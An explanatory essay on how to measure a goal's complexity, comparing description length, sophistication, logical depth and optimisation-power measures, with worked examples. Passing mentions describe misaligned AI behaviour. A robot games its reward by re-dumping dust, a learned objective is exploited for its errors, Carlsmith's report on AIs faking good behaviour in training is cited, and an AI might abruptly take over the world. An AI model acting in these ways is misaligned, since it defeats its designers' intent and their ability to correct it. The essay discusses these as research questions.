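# How to Measure the Complexity of a Goal, and What This Means for Defining Intelligence

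## What "a complex goal" can mean, and which definitions of intelligence use it

Under several definitions of intelligence, an agent (a person, an animal, a program or anything else that acts) is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve complex goals. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used the phrase for more than two decades, and public bodies now use it too, but they have not agreed on how to measure a goal's complexity, and most have never proposed a measure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the criteria people use to classify AI systems, contrasts turning off a light switch with acing a medical board exam, and describes goal complexity as "conceptually intuitive" but "difficult to articulate".

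### Definitions that rest on the phrase

The best-known version comes from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence". Legg and Hutter (2007) give it as "achieving complex goals in complex environments" in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, a survey of some seventy definitions. In an earlier short post to a mailing list, *intelligence*, Goertzel (2002) proposed "the ability to achieve a variety of complex goals", with complex environments as an optional extra. Goertzel conceded in the post that the definition becomes rigorous only when someone attaches a mathematical notion of complexity to it. Such notions, Goertzel added, "tend to rely on slippery things like Universal Turing Machines" (idealised computers that can run any program), which makes them hard to connect to an IQ test.

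Two months later, Goertzel (2002) explained the slogan in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*. Other things equal, the greater the total complexity of the set of goals an organism can achieve, the greater its intelligence, and the same holds for the environments in which it achieves them. This definition requires complexity to be a quantity, because it compares amounts of complexity. Goertzel warns that putting the definition into mathematics involves "a number of arbitrary decisions", and doubts that doing so adds much, because nobody had yet used the result in calculations or proofs.

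In *Life 3.0*, a popular book on the future of AI, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) defines intelligence as "ability to accomplish complex goals", without mentioning the environment. In an interview, Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, Tegmark explained that a broad definition guards against "carbon chauvinism", the attitude that only things made of cells or carbon atoms can be smart. The book calls "complex" a deliberately vague word. Ability comes in degrees (a toddler may speak ten words or five hundred), and Tegmark sees little interest in choosing a cutoff. To compare two programs, Tegmark asks whether one is at least as good as the other at every goal and strictly better at one or more. A program that only plays chess and a program that only plays Go therefore can't be ranked against each other. This comparison doesn't require any goal to be complex, so Tegmark, unlike Goertzel, can leave the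 word vague.

Public bodies need the word "complex" for a third purpose, to separate AI from other technology. In 2018 the European Commission had a working definition of AI as systems that act "to achieve specific goals". The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *A definition of AI* (2018) replaced this with systems that act "given a complex goal", but did not explain what makes a goal complex or why "specific" was no longer adequate. Its running example is a robot that cleans a floor when the floor is dirty. The robot uses a picture to select between cleaning and staying still, which is the same kind of selection as a thermostat switching between on and off. The group points out that it is hard for a machine to tell from a picture whether the floor is dirty. That difficulty seems to lie in perception rather than in the goal, though one could reply that "clean" is itself complicated to define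 in pixels, which would make the goal complex.

Official and technical documents still use the phrase. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* describes agentic AI as systems of co-ordinated agents that "pursue complex objectives autonomously over extended periods". Inria (2026), the French computer science institute, quotes a technical survey that defines such systems as "designed to pursue complex goals". OpenAI also includes goal complexity as one dimension of "agenticness", a scale that *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) adapts.

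Some definitions of intelligence don't mention complex goals. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and formalized it as a measure called universal intelligence. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) say that this definition and Goertzel's fundamentally agree, but that Goertzel's puts more emphasis on what an agent can do in the real world.

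### Goals, outcomes and policies

The expert group's cleaning robot can illustrate the basic concepts if its floor shrinks to two tiles, each of them either clean or dirty.

The outcome space is the set of all results that could occur, described at some chosen level of detail. If a robot cleans a floor with two tiles, there are four outcomes: both clean, both dirty, only the left clean, or only the right clean. If we also care which tile the robot ends up on, the same robot and floor have eight outcomes.

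A goal is what a system is trying to bring about. The simplest way to write one down is as a set of acceptable outcomes, which here has one member, "both clean". *General agents contain world models* (2025), a theoretical paper on what capable agents must know about their surroundings, defines a goal as a set of goal states together with an operator that specifies when the agent must reach them. Under this definition, "clean by noon" and "clean eventually" are different goals with the same goal states.

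A utility function gives each outcome a number instead of sorting outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. It might assign 2 to both tiles being clean, 1 to one tile being clean and 0 to neither. A reward is a number the agent receives as it acts, such as one point each time a tile turns from dirty to clean. An agent can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A robot that keeps emptying its dust bag onto the floor and sweeping the dust up again will keep collecting reward, even though the floor is seldom clean. Anyone who asks how complex "the goal" is should therefore first say which kind of goal they mean.

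The environment is everything the agent interacts with, including the tiles, the dirt, and a dog with muddy paws. After each action, the agent receives an observation from the environment, such as a new camera picture, and in some models a reward. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after each possible history of actions and observations. An example for the robot is "If this tile looks dirty, clean it; otherwise move to the other one."

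*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives an example that shows the difference between a goal and a policy. In one situation, a rat has the goal of reaching a big yellow cheese and a small blue one. In another, its goal is to reach the big yellow cheese and a small pink one. Combining the two goals gives a larger goal, to reach all three cheeses. Combining the two behaviours does not generally give the best behaviour for that larger goal, because the best route past three cheeses may not be the two old routes joined together. We may therefore learn little about the policy that the whole goal requires by measuring the complexity of the goal's parts.

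The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. In a 2016 essay, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asked how anyone could tell what has a goal. According to Matuschak's notes in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton's answer, which borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that having a goal depends on the relation between a system and an observer. For example, a resident understands a thermostat best as trying to keep the house warm, whereas a technician repairing it does better to think about its mechanism. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reaches a similar position by examining formal methods for detecting goals, and concludes that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure".

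If that is right, nobody can find out how complex a thermostat's goal is by taking the thermostat apart. The difficulty is smaller when an assessor states the goal in advance and then checks whether the agent achieves it. Weinbaum and Veitas object to this procedure because they think a definition that starts from a clearly defined goal overlooks how an agent comes to have goals, a process that already involves a kind of intelligence. This is a reasonable objection to the definitions, but it doesn't settle how complex a stated goal is.

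### Kolmogorov complexity

Most attempts to make "complex" precise go back to a quantity named after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a given reference machine, in effect a given programming language. In symbols, with U for the reference machine and p for a program,

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

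A 17-character Python program can print a string of a trillion zeros. At eight bits per character, the program is 136 bits long, so the string's K is at most 136 with Python as the reference machine. If a string instead records a trillion fair coin tosses as binary digits, the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole string, or something just as long, plus an instruction to print it.

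This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, and each program prints at most one string. Fewer than one string in a million can therefore have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. In a string of a trillion bits, 20 bits is negligible, so the K of the coin-toss string is about a trillion.

The length of any program that prints a string is an upper limit on the string's K. No general method can confirm that no shorter program exists, because some shorter candidates keep running without printing anything, and no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop.

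K applies to strings, so to use it on a goal, someone must choose a string to represent the goal: the instruction, a program that checks for success, or a record of the finished result. That choice already depends on what "complex goal" means.

### Three readings of "complex goal"

"A complex goal" can mean one with high descriptive complexity, where it takes a lot of detail to specify exactly what counts as success. An example is seating two hundred wedding guests in particular chairs when no simple rule determines who sits where.

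A complex goal can also be one whose result has a great deal of organised structure, like a mechanical watch or a national railway timetable. The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd hold that no single concept could capture everything people mean by complexity, but that effective complexity comes closest to ordinary usage. They define it as the length of a highly compressed description of an entity's regularities, so features that count as random or incidental do not add to it. The watch has a good deal of effective complexity. The trillion zeros have hardly any, because their one regularity takes a line to describe. The trillion coin tosses also have hardly any, despite their enormous K, because they have next to no regularities.

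A complex goal can also mean one that is hard to achieve because success takes a lot of work, search, skill or luck. Two definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection refer to this difficulty without using the word "complex". Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined it as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like "an immense search space". The psychologist George Stoddard, in the same collection, lists difficulty and complexity separately, so he evidently did not consider them synonyms.

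A goal can be long to state, hard to achieve, or aimed at a highly structured outcome, and a goal with one of these properties may lack the others. "Settle whether P equals NP" means finding out whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It takes one line to state, but mathematicians have failed to do it for half a century. The wedding seating plan takes pages to state, but placing the name cards takes only an afternoon. "Grow an oak from this acorn" is short to state and requires little more than patience from the gardener, because soil, sunlight and the acorn's genes do the rest, yet the oak has far more structure than any watch.

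A single author can use more than one of these readings. In *Structure of Intelligence* (1993), Goertzel weighted a system's success by the computational complexity of optimising its objective, which is a form of difficulty. His 2002 account refers to the complexity of the goals themselves, which is closer to intricacy because the document defines its other concepts in terms of patterns. Tegmark links complex goals to complex functions, the rules by which a machine turns inputs into outputs. This concerns the complexity of the policy, which need not match how complicated the outcome is or how long a description it needs.

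### Five example goals

Any proposed criterion can be tried on the same five goals. The details matter, because small changes to them can change the answer.

- Switch on a lamp. The lamp works and its switch is within reach.
- Open a lock with an unknown 40-bit code in one try. There are 2⁴⁰ possible codes, about 1.1 trillion, all equally likely, and the agent has no clue to the right one.
- Type out a given list of one million random digits. The list lies in front of the agent, and the copy must contain no errors.
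- Solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. In this puzzle a stack of discs, each smaller than the one below it, stands on one of three pegs. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one.
- Win at Go against a strong player. Go is a board game in which two players surround territory with stones; here the board is the full 19 by 19 grid and the opponent is a human professional.

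### Four tests for a criterion

A criterion should give a goal the same score however the goal is worded. "The lamp is on" and "the lamp is not off" describe the same outcomes, so they should score the same, as should a Finnish translation. Counting the words in an instruction fails this test. A change in the level of detail is a less obvious case. Adding the robot's final position to the description of the two tiles doesn't change the cleaning task, but it does change the outcome space, so a criterion that uses outcome spaces has to account for such changes.

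A goal's complexity score should also not depend on the agent being assessed. If a goal counted as complex whenever that agent found it hard, a weak agent could achieve complex goals by struggling through simple ones, and an excellent agent would rarely meet a complex goal. Someone who equates complexity with difficulty may reject this requirement on the grounds that difficulty is always relative to an agent. The natural solution is to measure every goal against one standard agent, which removes the circularity but requires the assessor to defend the choice of standard.

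A criterion for goal complexity should rank clear cases correctly. If it ranks the light switch above the medical exam, it isn't measuring what people mean by a complex goal. This pair is a good test because the exam is more complex on all three readings: it takes longer to specify, a correct set of answers has more structure, and passing is harder. The oak and the seating plan would be a poor test, since people will rank them differently depending on which reading they have in mind.

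Lastly, someone should be able to estimate the score with a finite amount of effort. Formal definitions tend to do badly here. Goertzel admitted in 1993 that there was "no apparent means of estimating" the intelligence of any given entity under the definition in his book. *Complexity Measures*, a notebook page, jokes that every discussion pays homage to Kolmogorov complexity and then sets it aside as "useless for any practical application". That is a little harsh, because an ordinary file compressor gives an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of any string, and a rough ranking may be all that an assessor needs. But the limit can be far too high. For example, a compressor finds almost no pattern in the first million decimal digits of pi beyond the fact that they are all digits, although a program of a few lines can print them.

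## Complexity as the length of a goal's description

The most direct way to apply Kolmogorov complexity to a goal is to take the shortest program that recognises success. The program receives a description of an outcome. For a goal written as a set of acceptable outcomes, it returns 1 if the outcome is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. For a utility function, it returns the utility. With g for the goal, x for an outcome and U for the reference machine,

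K(g) = min { length(p) : U(p, x) = g(x) for every outcome x }.

A floor with 20 tiles, each clean or dirty, has 2²⁰ outcomes, about a million. "Every tile is clean" is a simple goal, because a program can check the tiles in order and return 0 at the first dirty one. But a goal can also be a set of outcomes that follows no rule. To test for that goal, a program needs something like a table with one bit for each outcome, or about a million bits. Almost all possible goals for this floor are of this kind, because there are far fewer short programs than goals.

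### The case for the criterion

A goal's description length doesn't depend on how the goal is worded, because the same program works for every wording. Irrelevant detail in the description of outcomes lengthens the program only by the few instructions needed to skip it. The formula also doesn't refer to any agent.

There is a catch. If outcomes arrive as camera images instead of a list of clean and dirty tiles, the program has to contain a way of recognising dirt, and that could take millions of bits. An assessor must therefore decide how to describe outcomes before measuring anything, and the expert group's cleaning robot has a simple or a complex goal depending on that decision. (Assessors who score reward functions have a further problem, because different functions can define the same goal.)

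Once the format and the reference machine are fixed, K(g) is an objective property of the goal. A different machine would give different numbers, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that the difference never exceeds a constant that depends only on the two machines. The criterion also applies to every goal whose achievement a program can check, and it scores them all in bits, whether the goal is making tea or proving a theorem.

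The main appeal of measuring complexity by description length is practical. Suppose a designer gives a system a goal through code, instructions, labelled examples or some mixture of these. If a learning program turns this material into the goal, the program and the material together describe the goal, so their combined length can't be less than K(g). On this argument, description length is the right measure of how much information a designer has to supply to a system that starts with none.

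### The claim that human values are complex

The criterion therefore matters to people who worry about the goals of powerful AI. Its best-known use is in the claim, associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until an outcome its user has specified occurs. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device can't interpret English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and asks for the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user also cares whether she is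 burned, whether the rescue traumatises her and, somewhat less, whether the family dog survives. Each added condition makes the wish longer. Yudkowsky concludes that a finite message could describe all the judgements the user would make, but that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small".

In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because readers had taken it as a prediction that AI systems would fail to understand people. He explained that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters for the goals a designer has to instill in a system.

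Arbital's article *Complexity of value* gives a fuller argument for the thesis. It starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. It argues that the list can't be reduced to a single item such as happiness, even if freedom makes people happier. An agent that cared only about happiness would promote freedom only until it had a better way to produce happiness. With enough power, it would create huge numbers of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. If we object to that future, we value freedom separately from happiness, and a description of our values has to include it.

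Arbital argues against a short formula that generates the whole list on the grounds that hardly any long strings can be compressed much. But this only shows that a string picked at random is unlikely to compress well, and human values didn't arise at random. Many things that look complicated, such as the motions of the planets, turned out to follow short rules.

The better argument for the complexity of human values is based on their origin. The wiki page *Complexity of Value* cites evolutionary psychology for the view that there was never any reason to expect evolved values to be simple. Natural selection left people with many separate drives, and nothing in the process would have combined them into one principle. I find no comparable account in the literature of how simple values would have originated, though a sceptic can fairly reply that much of the brain's complexity has nothing to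 do with values.

It takes information to describe the verbal tics of Tourette's syndrome, or exactly how easily someone gets hooked on gambling, but few people would keep these traits on reflection.

No one has a good estimate of the total. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, which limits what inheritance alone can contribute. Arbital's article claims only that Frankena's list won't fit in a page of Python code, which is far smaller than 750 megabytes.

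Kolmogorov complexity is also awkward for this purpose because it ignores running time. Arbital concedes that a tiny program could perhaps simulate one evolutionary history after another, a hundred billion intelligent species in all, and pick out one that resembles humanity. Human values would then have a very short description, however long Frankena's list is. Arbital sensibly sets such programs aside because they would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and destroy vast numbers of minds. But this means the thesis is about the shortest *usable* description, which K doesn't measure.

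### Katja Grace's reply

The thesis is usually paired with a second one, that value is fragile. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky wrote that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". Arbital gives the example of an AI that has 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of a good life. If the missing 50 bytes contain the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy it, the result may be worth nothing. But a long description isn't necessarily fragile. For most purposes, a copy of a million-digit list with one wrong digit is nearly as good as a perfect copy.

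In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, the AI researcher Katja Grace questions both halves of the argument. In the standard examples, a writer spends an hour describing a good future and forgets something like boredom or consciousness. Grace suggests that a hundred people who spent a hundred years on the description might come fairly close, and that machine learning might do even better. Someone who specifies a human face by hand may forget the nostrils, whereas a system that has learned from examples makes different errors, and most of its faces look very much like faces. Learned values might also be only slightly off, in a way we could tolerate.

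Grace also thinks the danger of small errors depends on how fast AI gains influence. If a system takes over the world abruptly, its mistakes may be permanent. If it becomes one large part of the world's systems and people can still modify it, the danger depends on whether they correct errors faster than its influence grows.

The comparison with faces is compatible with human values having a long description. A network that generates convincing faces stores what it has learned in millions of numbers, but its designers didn't have to write them by hand because photographs supplied the information. So Grace can accept that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity and still deny that this makes them hard to supply. K(g) limits the information that has to get into the system, but it is a poor guide to how much work it takes to put it there.

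It is harder to say whether learned values would be close enough. A commenter on Grace's essay objects that a system maximising a learned score will find and exploit the score's errors, whereas a face generator is under no such pressure. A more recent essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, grants that AI systems may have strange drives, much as image classifiers fall for altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person. But it suggests that more powerful systems could plausibly generalise from such drives at least as safely as current ones do. A better estimate of K wouldn't settle this disagreement, which is about fragility.

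### Complex values and complex outcomes

The cryptographer Wei Dai accepts that human values are complex but warns that complex values need not produce a complex future. Dai imagines an alien that has all the values of a typical human and also wants, far more than anything else, to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter whose only function is to experience pleasure. While it can't do this, the alien behaves much like a normal person. But if a superintelligent AI inherits the alien's values, the universe ends up filled with one repeated thing, even though those values are at least as complex as ours.

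Something similar could be true of people. Most human desires are easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, and perhaps only a few would remain unsatisfied. Those few would then shape most of the future. Dai notes that this assumes values are added together. If they are multiplied instead, so that pleasure without friendship is worth nothing, the easily satisfied desires still matter.

In the discussion that followed, a critic argued that people more often make the opposite mistake and assume that a complex outcome must come from complex values. An organism that only tries to have as many offspring as possible can produce immense diversity. The goal "win at Go" is short, but it has led to very elaborate programs. Dai agreed that simple values needn't lead to simple outcomes.

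Another participant replied that, if "complex" means Kolmogorov complexity, a simple goal always has a simple best outcome. Suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes. A program can list them, compute the utility of each and print the first one with the highest score. With O for the set of outcomes, u for the utility function and x* for the outcome printed,

K(x*) ≤ K(O) + K(u) + c,

where c is the small cost of the search instructions. If the set and the utility function both have short descriptions, so does the winner.

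The critic's side replied that filling the universe with orgasmium would involve interstellar travel, nuclear fusion and possibly war with other civilisations, and that a record of how it actually happened would take a great many bits, because it would depend on the details of the galaxy. A simple goal can also have many solutions, most of them complex. The equation sin(x) = 0 holds at every whole multiple of π, including multiples that take a million random digits to write down. But it also holds at 0, so the participants settled on the narrower claim that a simple problem never has *only* complex solutions. Even the very long proof of the four-colour theorem can be described briefly as the first valid proof that a systematic search would find.

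This is mathematically correct, but it shows how far K is from the ordinary meaning of "complex". Finzi and colleagues make the same complaint using the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games from their rules, without studying human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, so by Kolmogorov's standard the trained network contains hardly any information beyond them. Yet the network is large and plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues think that saying AlphaZero learned next to nothing is "clearly missing the mark", and they blame the theory's assumption of unlimited computing power.

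### Pointing at a goal instead of describing it

So far, the program that tests for success has started with no information about the world. Most agents already know a lot, and a designer can use that knowledge. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. For a goal g and an agent's world model w (its internal representation of its surroundings), K(g|w) is the length of the shortest test for success that can use the model. K(g|w) is at most slightly greater than K(g), because the program can ignore the model, and it can be far smaller.

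The list of a million random digits is the clearest case. A test that has to contain the list needs millions of bits, but if the agent can see the list on a sheet of paper, the instruction "type out the list on that sheet" is enough. The two goals differ slightly, because if someone swapped the sheet, the instruction would call for different digits. As long as no one does, the same copy satisfies both.

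In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates how few bits it can take to point to a goal. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a thousand trillion) in its world model, any of which could become its goal, an efficient encoding can pick out an average one with 50 bits. If each parameter (an adjustable number in a neural network) stores one bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the capacity of a model with a trillion parameters.

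Anyone describing how complex a goal is therefore needs to specify what the agent already knows. Matthew Barnett applies this reasoning to human values in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users intended. Barnett expected that a short program could soon query such a model about whether an outcome was good and use the answer as an adequate substitute for human judgement. On this view, the complexity of value shows only that an AI must learn human values, because nobody can write them out by hand.

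Critics replied that "telephone a stranger and ask what is good" is also a short program, but that nobody thinks it solves the problem. They also distinguish a system that can predict human judgements from one that acts on them. Barnett accepts that distinction and doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. The two sides can agree that K(values) is large and that K(values | a good language model) is small. They disagree about how much the shorter description helps, which depends on whether designers can make a system pursue the values it picks out.

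The conditional version has a serious drawback as a measure of goals. The same goal scores low for an agent that has the right concept and high for one that doesn't, so complexity again depends on the agent being assessed. Using one standard world model for every agent would avoid this, if the assessor can justify the choice of model.

### Scores for the five goals

The estimates below assume that outcomes are given as structured records, such as the state of the lamp or the moves of the game, and that the reference machine runs a language like Python, with each character counted as eight bits. The estimates are rough, but the differences between them are large.

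| Goal | What the test must contain | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on a lamp | A check that the lamp is on | 100 bits |
| Open the 40-bit lock in one try | A check that the lock is open and that there was one attempt | 200 bits |
| Tower of Hanoi, 20 discs | The rules and the final position | 2,000 bits |
| Win at Go | The rules and the method of scoring | 10,000 bits |
| Type out a million random digits | The digits themselves | 3.32 million bits |

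Each random decimal digit carries log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.32, which gives the figure for the list. The lock scores low because the test only checks whether it opened. If the record showed the keys pressed and not the state of the lock, the test would have to include the code, which would add 40 bits. A Tower of Hanoi with a thousand discs would score almost the same as one with 20, since only the number in the program changes. For Go, a test that also confirms the opponent is a professional must include some way to identify professionals, but the opponent's skill adds nothing else to the length.

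The criterion correctly ranks the medical exam above the light switch, because a test of whether someone has passed must include a marking scheme. But it also rates copying out digits as more than three hundred times as complex as winning at Go, even though anyone who can type could do the copying in a few free days.

If an agent's world model already includes the sheet, the lamp, the lock, the puzzle and the game, pointing to each goal takes only a few dozen bits. The conditional score then no longer overstates the complexity of the list, but it barely differs between the other goals, so "Win this game of Go" scores about the same as "switch on this lamp".

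### Noise, sophistication and logical depth

The list scores so high because K counts randomness as complexity. Good compressors store English prose in about two bits per character, so typing out a million characters of a novel scores lower than typing out a million random digits. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) gives a purer example, comparing a random string of n bits with a much longer string that records which programs shorter than n bits eventually stop. Both have a complexity of about n, although the second has an extremely complicated structure and the first has none.

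Sophistication, an idea that goes back to Kolmogorov, is meant to count only the structure. It splits a description into a program that captures the regularities and data that fill in the rest. The sophistication of a string is the length of the shortest such program, provided that program and data together are at most c bits longer than the shortest description of the string. For the digit list, the program is "accept only an exact copy of the following data", and the digits are the data. The score falls from 3.32 million bits to perhaps a hundred, well below the score for Go. Gell-Mann and Lloyd's effective complexity gives the same values up to logarithmic terms.

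This corrects the ranking of the list, but Go still can't score more than the length of its rules. A correct tax return, under thousands of pages of tax law, would be far more sophisticated than a win at Go. That may be right if "complex" means intricate, but it doesn't help someone who means difficult. Sophistication is also hard to use. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) says that it separates "interesting" from "random" information more cleanly than other measures but is uncomputable, like K. Antunes and colleagues prove that it is also unstable, because for some strings a slight increase in the allowance c lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. A string's sophistication therefore depends on the choice of c, so an assessor has no single number to report.

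The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a different remedy, logical depth, in 1988. The logical depth of a string is roughly the time its shortest program takes to run. More exactly, it is the shortest running time among all programs within c bits of the minimum length. A random string is shallow because its shortest program just prints it, and a string of zeros is shallow too. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, an overview of the field, gives π as an example of something deep, though fast methods for computing π make it only mildly deep.

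Depth treats noise correctly, but it doesn't make winning at Go a complex goal. The test for a win is short and quick to run, so the goal is shallow. A perfect *strategy* for Go may be deep. A short program could find one by searching every possible game, but it would run for longer than any computer could last. If no program of similar length is much faster, the strategy is very deep. AlphaZero's success shows that beating a professional doesn't require perfect play, so a strategy that is good enough to do that is much less deep. In both cases, an assessor who uses depth this way is measuring the work of achieving the goal rather than the goal's description.

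## Complexity as the smallness of the target among possible outcomes

One can measure a goal's complexity by how few of the possible outcomes would satisfy it, rather than by how long the goal takes to state. A goal that is short to state can still be satisfied by very few outcomes. For example, a program can check in a line or two whether the 40-bit lock is open, but only one code in about 1.1 trillion opens it.

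The idea began as a way to score agents. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a score that needs two inputs: a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best, and some way of counting or weighing the outcomes. The assessor finds the share of all outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and converts that share into bits. With x for the achieved outcome and OP for optimisation power,

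OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later post that tries to improve the measure, describes an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the agent scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the shares get so small. For example, it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

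The same formula can score a goal. If the goal is a set of acceptable outcomes, we can treat all of them as equally good and better than everything else. Any agent that meets the goal then earns the same number of bits, the goal's smallness:

smallness(G) = −log₂ (number of outcomes in G ÷ number of all outcomes).

If the goal is a utility function or an ordering, someone first has to choose a threshold for success, such as "at least as good as the second best", because a ranking alone doesn't define one.

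For the robot with two tiles, "both clean" is one outcome in four, or 2 bits. If we also record which tile the robot ends up on, the goal covers two outcomes in eight, which is still 2 bits. On the floor with 20 tiles, "every tile is clean" is one outcome in 2²⁰, or 20 bits. A goal that follows no rule usually contains about half of the roughly one million outcomes on this floor, so its smallness is about 1 bit, although its description takes about a million bits. Most possible goals for this floor are of this kind, so they are close to the maximum complexity when measured by description length but close to the minimum when measured by smallness.

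### A score that needs no language

The best argument for measuring a goal's complexity by the smallness of its target is that the result doesn't depend on how anyone states the goal. This measure doesn't require writing the goal as a program, so nobody has to choose a reference machine. It also applies to goals that nobody has ever put into words.

This measure also applies to any system that affects what happens, with or without a mind. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) compares a rock with a rocket on an imaginary planet. The rock ends up at the bottom of a crater, almost regardless of what is inside it. The rocket carries samples back to Earth, which it can do only because its sensors, computers and controls are arranged in a very specific way. Altair calls the rocket's outcome much more impressive. The rocket's target is also smaller by this measure, because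 Earth is a far smaller share of the places where the samples could have ended up than the crater is of the places where the rock could have.

If two goals are independent, the chance of meeting both at random is the product of the two chances, so their complexities in bits add. For example, opening two independent 40-bit locks scores 80 bits.

The bits also measure how surprising the outcome would be if nothing had been steering towards it, and Yudkowsky infers that highly optimised outcomes are strong evidence of an optimiser. A commenter on the essay pointed out that if every optimiser that could be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. To weigh the evidence, we also need to know how likely the outcome would be with an optimiser at work.

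The score does not depend on how much is at stake. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly scores one bit.

### Luck and Flint's target set

Someone who correctly guesses a 40-bit code scores 40 bits, but only by luck. Without information about the code, no agent has a better than 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of guessing it, so opening the lock is a demanding goal that can't distinguish a highly intelligent agent from one that guesses at random. A definition of intelligence that rewards agents for achieving such goals must therefore be based on more than one result.

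One remedy is to score the action instead of the outcome, by averaging the optimisation power of the outcomes it might lead to. A wrong guess at the code scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good as failure. A correct guess scores 40 bits but has a probability of only 2⁻⁴⁰, so guessing scores 40 × 2⁻⁴⁰ bits on average, which is almost zero, while the goal's smallness remains 40.

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, includes reliability in the definition of optimisation. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint calls a physical process an optimising system if it reliably ends up in one of a few target configurations, even when it starts from very different places and is disturbed. The target set corresponds to a goal's set of acceptable outcomes, and the basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system reaches the target set. The rock is an optimising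 system under this definition because it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the crater's slope, but the lucky guesser is not, because a slightly different guess would have failed.

Flint's definition determines whether a system optimises, but doesn't give a number of bits. Dividing the size of the basin by the size of the target would give one, and would replace "all possible outcomes" with a narrower set that we can investigate by experiment. But the result would depend on the system as well as the goal. A better robot can clean a floor from messier starting points, so its basin is larger and "the floor is clean" would score higher for it than for a worse robot.

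### What would have happened anyway

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which they rarely are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a default distribution p, the probabilities of outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. Optimisation power becomes

OP(x) = −log₂ (probability under p of an outcome at least as good as x),

and a goal's smallness becomes −log₂ p(G). Two bits now means that the default chance of doing this well was one in four.

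Suppose that, because of the dog, each of the cleaning robot's two tiles would be clean only one time in 32 without the robot, independently of the other. Both would be clean one time in 1,024, so by this measure the robot's goal scores 10 bits instead of 2. A goal that would come about anyway, such as "the sun rises tomorrow", scores almost zero.

The default distribution also lets the environment affect the score. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The two goals score the same if we count all possible states of the world equally, but with a default distribution the desert taco scores higher because tacos seldom turn up there. The commenter objects, however, that choosing this distribution is "the entire problem, basically", because anyone who knows how unlikely a taco is in the desert has already worked out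 most of what makes the task hard.

That is a fair description of the work involved, though it doesn't make the measure circular. An assessor can often estimate a default by leaving the agent out and watching what happens. This works for floors and tacos. It works badly for the lock, which will never open if nobody touches it. Its default probability is then 0 and its smallness is infinite, so to get 40 bits the assessor has to take "enter a random code" as the default. (Whether any choice of default is the natural one is a separate question.)

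### Utilities in place of rankings

An ordering of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. With three equally likely outcomes, the second best scores log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests that it should score more in the first case.

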